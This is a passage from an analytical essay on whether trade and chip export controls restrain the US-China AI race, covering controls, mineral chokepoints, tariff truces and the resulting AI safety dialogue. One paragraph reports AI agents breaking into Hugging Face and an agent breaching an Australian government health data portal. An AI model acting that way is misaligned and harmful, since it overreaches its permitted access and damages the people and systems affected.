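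This case is the most encouraging for supporters of market integration, but it can't show that trade made the difference, because the alliance came first and made the trade politically safe. A chip race between allies also posed no danger to the rest of the world, so it isn't evidence of whether trade would make rivals more careful with a dangerous technology.

### Governments as customers

The greatest difference between AI and the military races is who pays. Private shipyards built many of the dreadnoughts, but governments ordered them, and shipyards had no reason to build one without an order. A government could therefore leave the race by placing no more orders, although shipbuilders and their political allies would complain. AI companies, however, sell to millions of customers. If the American and Chinese governments both lost interest in superintelligence, their companies would still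 have commercial reasons to build better models, and only a law could stop them.

Trade affects an AI race more directly than it affected the naval race between Britain and Germany. Selling cloth to Germany did little to help Britain design a better battleship, but an AI company can spend its revenue from foreign customers on training its next model.

Commercial markets also create gains that the rivals could share, whereas neither Tirpitz's fleet nor the Royal Navy earned profits to divide. Trade's failure to stop the naval race is therefore only weak evidence that sharing the gains from AI would fail, and hostile powers have never tried it. But the German government didn't build its fleet for profit, and Washington and Beijing may not want AI mainly for profit either.

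## What trade has done to the race between the United States and China since 2022

The United States and China are the first military rivals to race for advanced AI while trading heavily with each other, so their dealings since 2022 are the closest thing to a direct test of market integration. They test only part of the idea, because neither country has offered the other a share of the profits from AI. The United States has restricted China's access to chips, China has restricted American access to minerals, and the two governments have negotiated about tariffs on goods such as toys and timber.

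### Four years of controls and truces

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It wanted to stop China from buying or manufacturing chips that would give it a military advantage. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, which stayed within the limits because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS banned the H800 a year after the first restrictions, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and more chipmaking equipment to the restrictions, according to the law firm Covington (2024). China retaliated that month by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

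In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and estimated that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, partly because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

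A tariff war began in February 2025, escalated in April and ended in a truce in South Korea on 30 October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China suspended sweeping new controls on rare earths, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, but few orders followed.

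Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, China promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028 (Fortune, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). On the eve of the September summit in Washington, they extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. At the summit they agreed on a framework for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) also lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

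On 16 November the United States tightened its chip controls again. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been able to use chips they couldn't import by renting them in foreign data centres. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

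China announced export controls on advanced walking robots on 30 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce was to expire.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have said the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese news outlet in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

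Executives may blame a shortage for problems that have other causes. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model is more convincing because it is specific. The company admitted that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributed this to using less compute in training.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first seemed. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. BIS had therefore already closed the gap that the model exposed in the first version of the controls. The reported training cost of $5.6 million also left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

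The H800's limits did make DeepSeek's engineers resourceful. To cope with slow connections between chips, they reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too. Once they did, the methods would no longer make up for DeepSeek's shortage of chips.

The controls probably also helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a Huawei chip over a better one from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, and called the controls a failure. He had an interest in getting them lifted, but Nvidia would be expected to lose sales if Chinese buyers were switching to domestic chips.

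Estimates of Chinese chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's upper limit.

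Some of this output relied on foreign parts. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found in 2025 that samples of Huawei's leading AI chip contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled foreign parts, so its early production figures are weak evidence of how many chips China could make alone.

China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a national fund for it in 2014. It has since discouraged its companies from buying some American chips that Washington allowed them to buy. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Because both governments have been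 reducing the number of American chips in China, it is hard to tell how much of China's progress in chipmaking is due to American controls.

Chinese companies still want more good chips than they can get at home. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, the think tank IFP had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. These figures suggest that the controls created a shortage, but that Chinese companies had found ways around much of it.

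If the new rule and better policing removed all the rented and smuggled compute, China would lose about two-fifths of its forecast total. In the ChinaTalk article on a possible American slowdown, 16 times as much compute corresponds to a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling lengthens the lead equally, each adds a little over three months, and losing two-fifths of its compute would set China back by about two months. That delay would matter if the race is decided by a few months, but it would hardly change a race that lasts for decades.

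In practice, enforcement will remove less. The rule's threshold equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months, so 750 similar chips could do the same work in about five. The latest models need much more computing power, and BIS counts linked data centres together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But a company could still serve its customers from several small, unconnected data centres.

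The quality of Chinese models doesn't show how much the controls have achieved. ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came fifth among about 500 in independent tests in June 2026. Chips may matter less than Washington thinks. Chinese companies may also have made up for a lack of chips by distilling American models. That same month, Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing this on a larger scale than anyone before.

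The export controls probably slowed Chinese AI and made China more determined to make its own chips. The evidence for the slowdown is stronger because it includes admissions from Chinese developers. If China eventually makes enough good chips, the United States will have gained a few years' advantage but lost a source of leverage.

### Did chokepoints restrain the two governments?

In 2025 each government used the other's dependence against it. The next table shows the main moves.

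| When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raised tariffs to 145% and blocked sales of the H20 | Raised tariffs to 125% and began requiring licences for seven rare earths |
| May to July | Cut tariffs, blocked and then restored sales of chip-design software, and agreed to allow the H20 again | Cut tariffs and approved more rare-earth exports |
| September and October | Extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, then threatened an extra 100% tariff | Announced much wider controls on rare earths |
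| November | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut tariffs by 10 percentage points | Suspended the new controls and its retaliatory tariffs |

China's control over minerals affected American policy. In May 2025 a shortage of rare-earth magnets made Ford close a Chicago car factory for a week. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over magnets. Few other countries could have replaced Chinese supplies quickly. For example, China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to American government estimates reported by the Hindustan Times.

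But the chokepoints didn't deter either government from restricting supplies. Each retreated only after the other's retaliation hurt it. China's ban on some mineral exports in December 2024 didn't prevent the American measures of 2025. Xu's "mutually assured economic pain" is therefore a better description of how the trade conflict stopped than of why either side would avoid starting one.

Both governments have been more careful since the truce. By July 2026 the Trump administration was holding back a blacklist of more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, to avoid worsening relations, according to ICAS. Trump also postponed tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," as quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

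China showed similar restraint when the United States introduced the rule on foreign data centres. Its commerce ministry said the rule broke the two presidents' understandings, and it warned of countermeasures. China could have retaliated simply by letting its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November, but it extended the pause to 10 January. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce but could still escalate if the United States went further.

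China's robot controls followed within a week. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, describes them as a tit-for-tat response to Washington's July restrictions on some foreign robots. Chinese companies shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, so the controls may give Beijing another source of leverage. But Citi analysts saw no immediate impact on the supply chain, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). Both governments were still adding restrictions, though these did less immediate damage than those of 2025.

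This restraint may also have reasons other than dependence. Trump wanted farm sales and a diplomatic success after his party lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. Xi wanted calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. The Supreme Court had also struck down many of Trump's tariffs, which left him with fewer ways to escalate.

China may also hope that restraint will bring it better chips. Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might sell it Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. In Copeland's theory, a state that expects to regain access has more to lose from a rupture. Congress could remove that expectation by passing the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation once the new Congress meets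 in January.

Both governments are also trying to depend less on each other. Trump signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand on the trip that produced the 2025 truce. From January 2027, American defence contractors will no longer be allowed to buy Chinese magnets, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article for German investors. If these efforts succeed, each side will be freer to restrict exports again.

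The restraint also applied only to the trade war. Nothing in the truce required either country to slow its AI development, and the July 2025 bargain sent China more chips in return for minerals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. A chokepoint that calms a trade dispute can therefore make the AI race more dangerous if the settlement helps the laggard catch up.

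### Did trade talks lead to AI safety talks?

The same officials often handled both trade and AI. Bessent, one of Trump's main trade negotiators, worked on the AI incident channel when he met Chinese officials before the September summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). He later described the AI dialogue and the Board of Trade in the same speech and said that Washington wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). Leaders who already have to meet to maintain a truce can easily add AI to the agenda.

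However, the two governments had discussed AI safety without a trade deal. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the same day Biden announced large tariff increases on Chinese goods, including electric cars. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BIS tightened chip controls about two weeks later. Trade peace is therefore not necessary for an agreement on AI, but it may help talks last, since no follow-up to the Geneva meeting was announced.

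AI accidents gave the governments another reason to talk. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA reports. These events may explain why the September agreement included an incident channel, but the talks were already under way by May, when officials discussed AI guardrails at the Beijing summit. Fudan University (2026) credited that summit with helping to make AI part of the two countries' strategic dialogue.

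The trade deals were also supposed to build trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was a relatively easy place to start and that success there could create more trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But by mid-November the governments still hadn't completed the tariff deal, even though it covered only uncontroversial goods. These include American fish, logs and cosmetics, and Chinese toys and children's car seats, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Guo Shan of Hutong Research asked how the countries could discuss a broader deal if they couldn't deliver one this small.

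Trade in AI chips may have made safety talks harder. Guo told CNA that such talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, partly because the Chinese government no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that cooperation was complicated because China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up. He thought the relationship might not allow much more than September's modest results.

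Putting those results into practice would take a lot of work. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. Bessent also expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be more useful for safety than a hotline used only after something has gone wrong.

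The agreement on military AI is modest too. Bessent said both sides had agreed that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The effect of this depends largely on what counts as major and as involvement. An army using a system like Maven could comply by having an officer briefly look over the list of targets and approve it. The agreement also does nothing to slow the development of more powerful AI, and in the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

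Trump was equally reluctant to accept limits. As the September summit began, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). The trade talks probably gave AI safety a regular place on the two leaders' agenda, but there is little sign that the talks made either government more willing to slow AI development.

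### One pair of countries and no comparison

Nobody can observe how the United States and China would have behaved without the chip controls or without their trade. If China is seven months behind, the controls may have failed to hold it back, or it might have been level with the United States without them. The truce may have led to the AI dialogue, or both may have happened because the two leaders wanted to avoid conflict that year. There is no second pair of rivals with similar technology and different trade policies to help separate these explanations.

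Total trade between the two countries is also a poor measure of market integration in AI. While negotiators discussed lower tariffs on toys, access to AI became less certain. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 18 days on security grounds, and even allies received no warning, according to ICAS. Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and switch to its own. We can't judge from the past four years whether a larger second-mover payoff would calm the race, because neither government has tried to provide one.

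Comparisons within China may be more informative. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the new threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Researchers could then compare Chinese developers that relied on those data centres with those that trained their models at home. If the developers that relied on foreign data centres fell behind, that would be good evidence that access to chips limits progress. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that lost access abroad would compete for chips at home and slow the others down too.

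It would also measure only speed. To find out whether trade makes developers more careful, researchers would need to know how much safety testing each company did before and after its access to chips changed.
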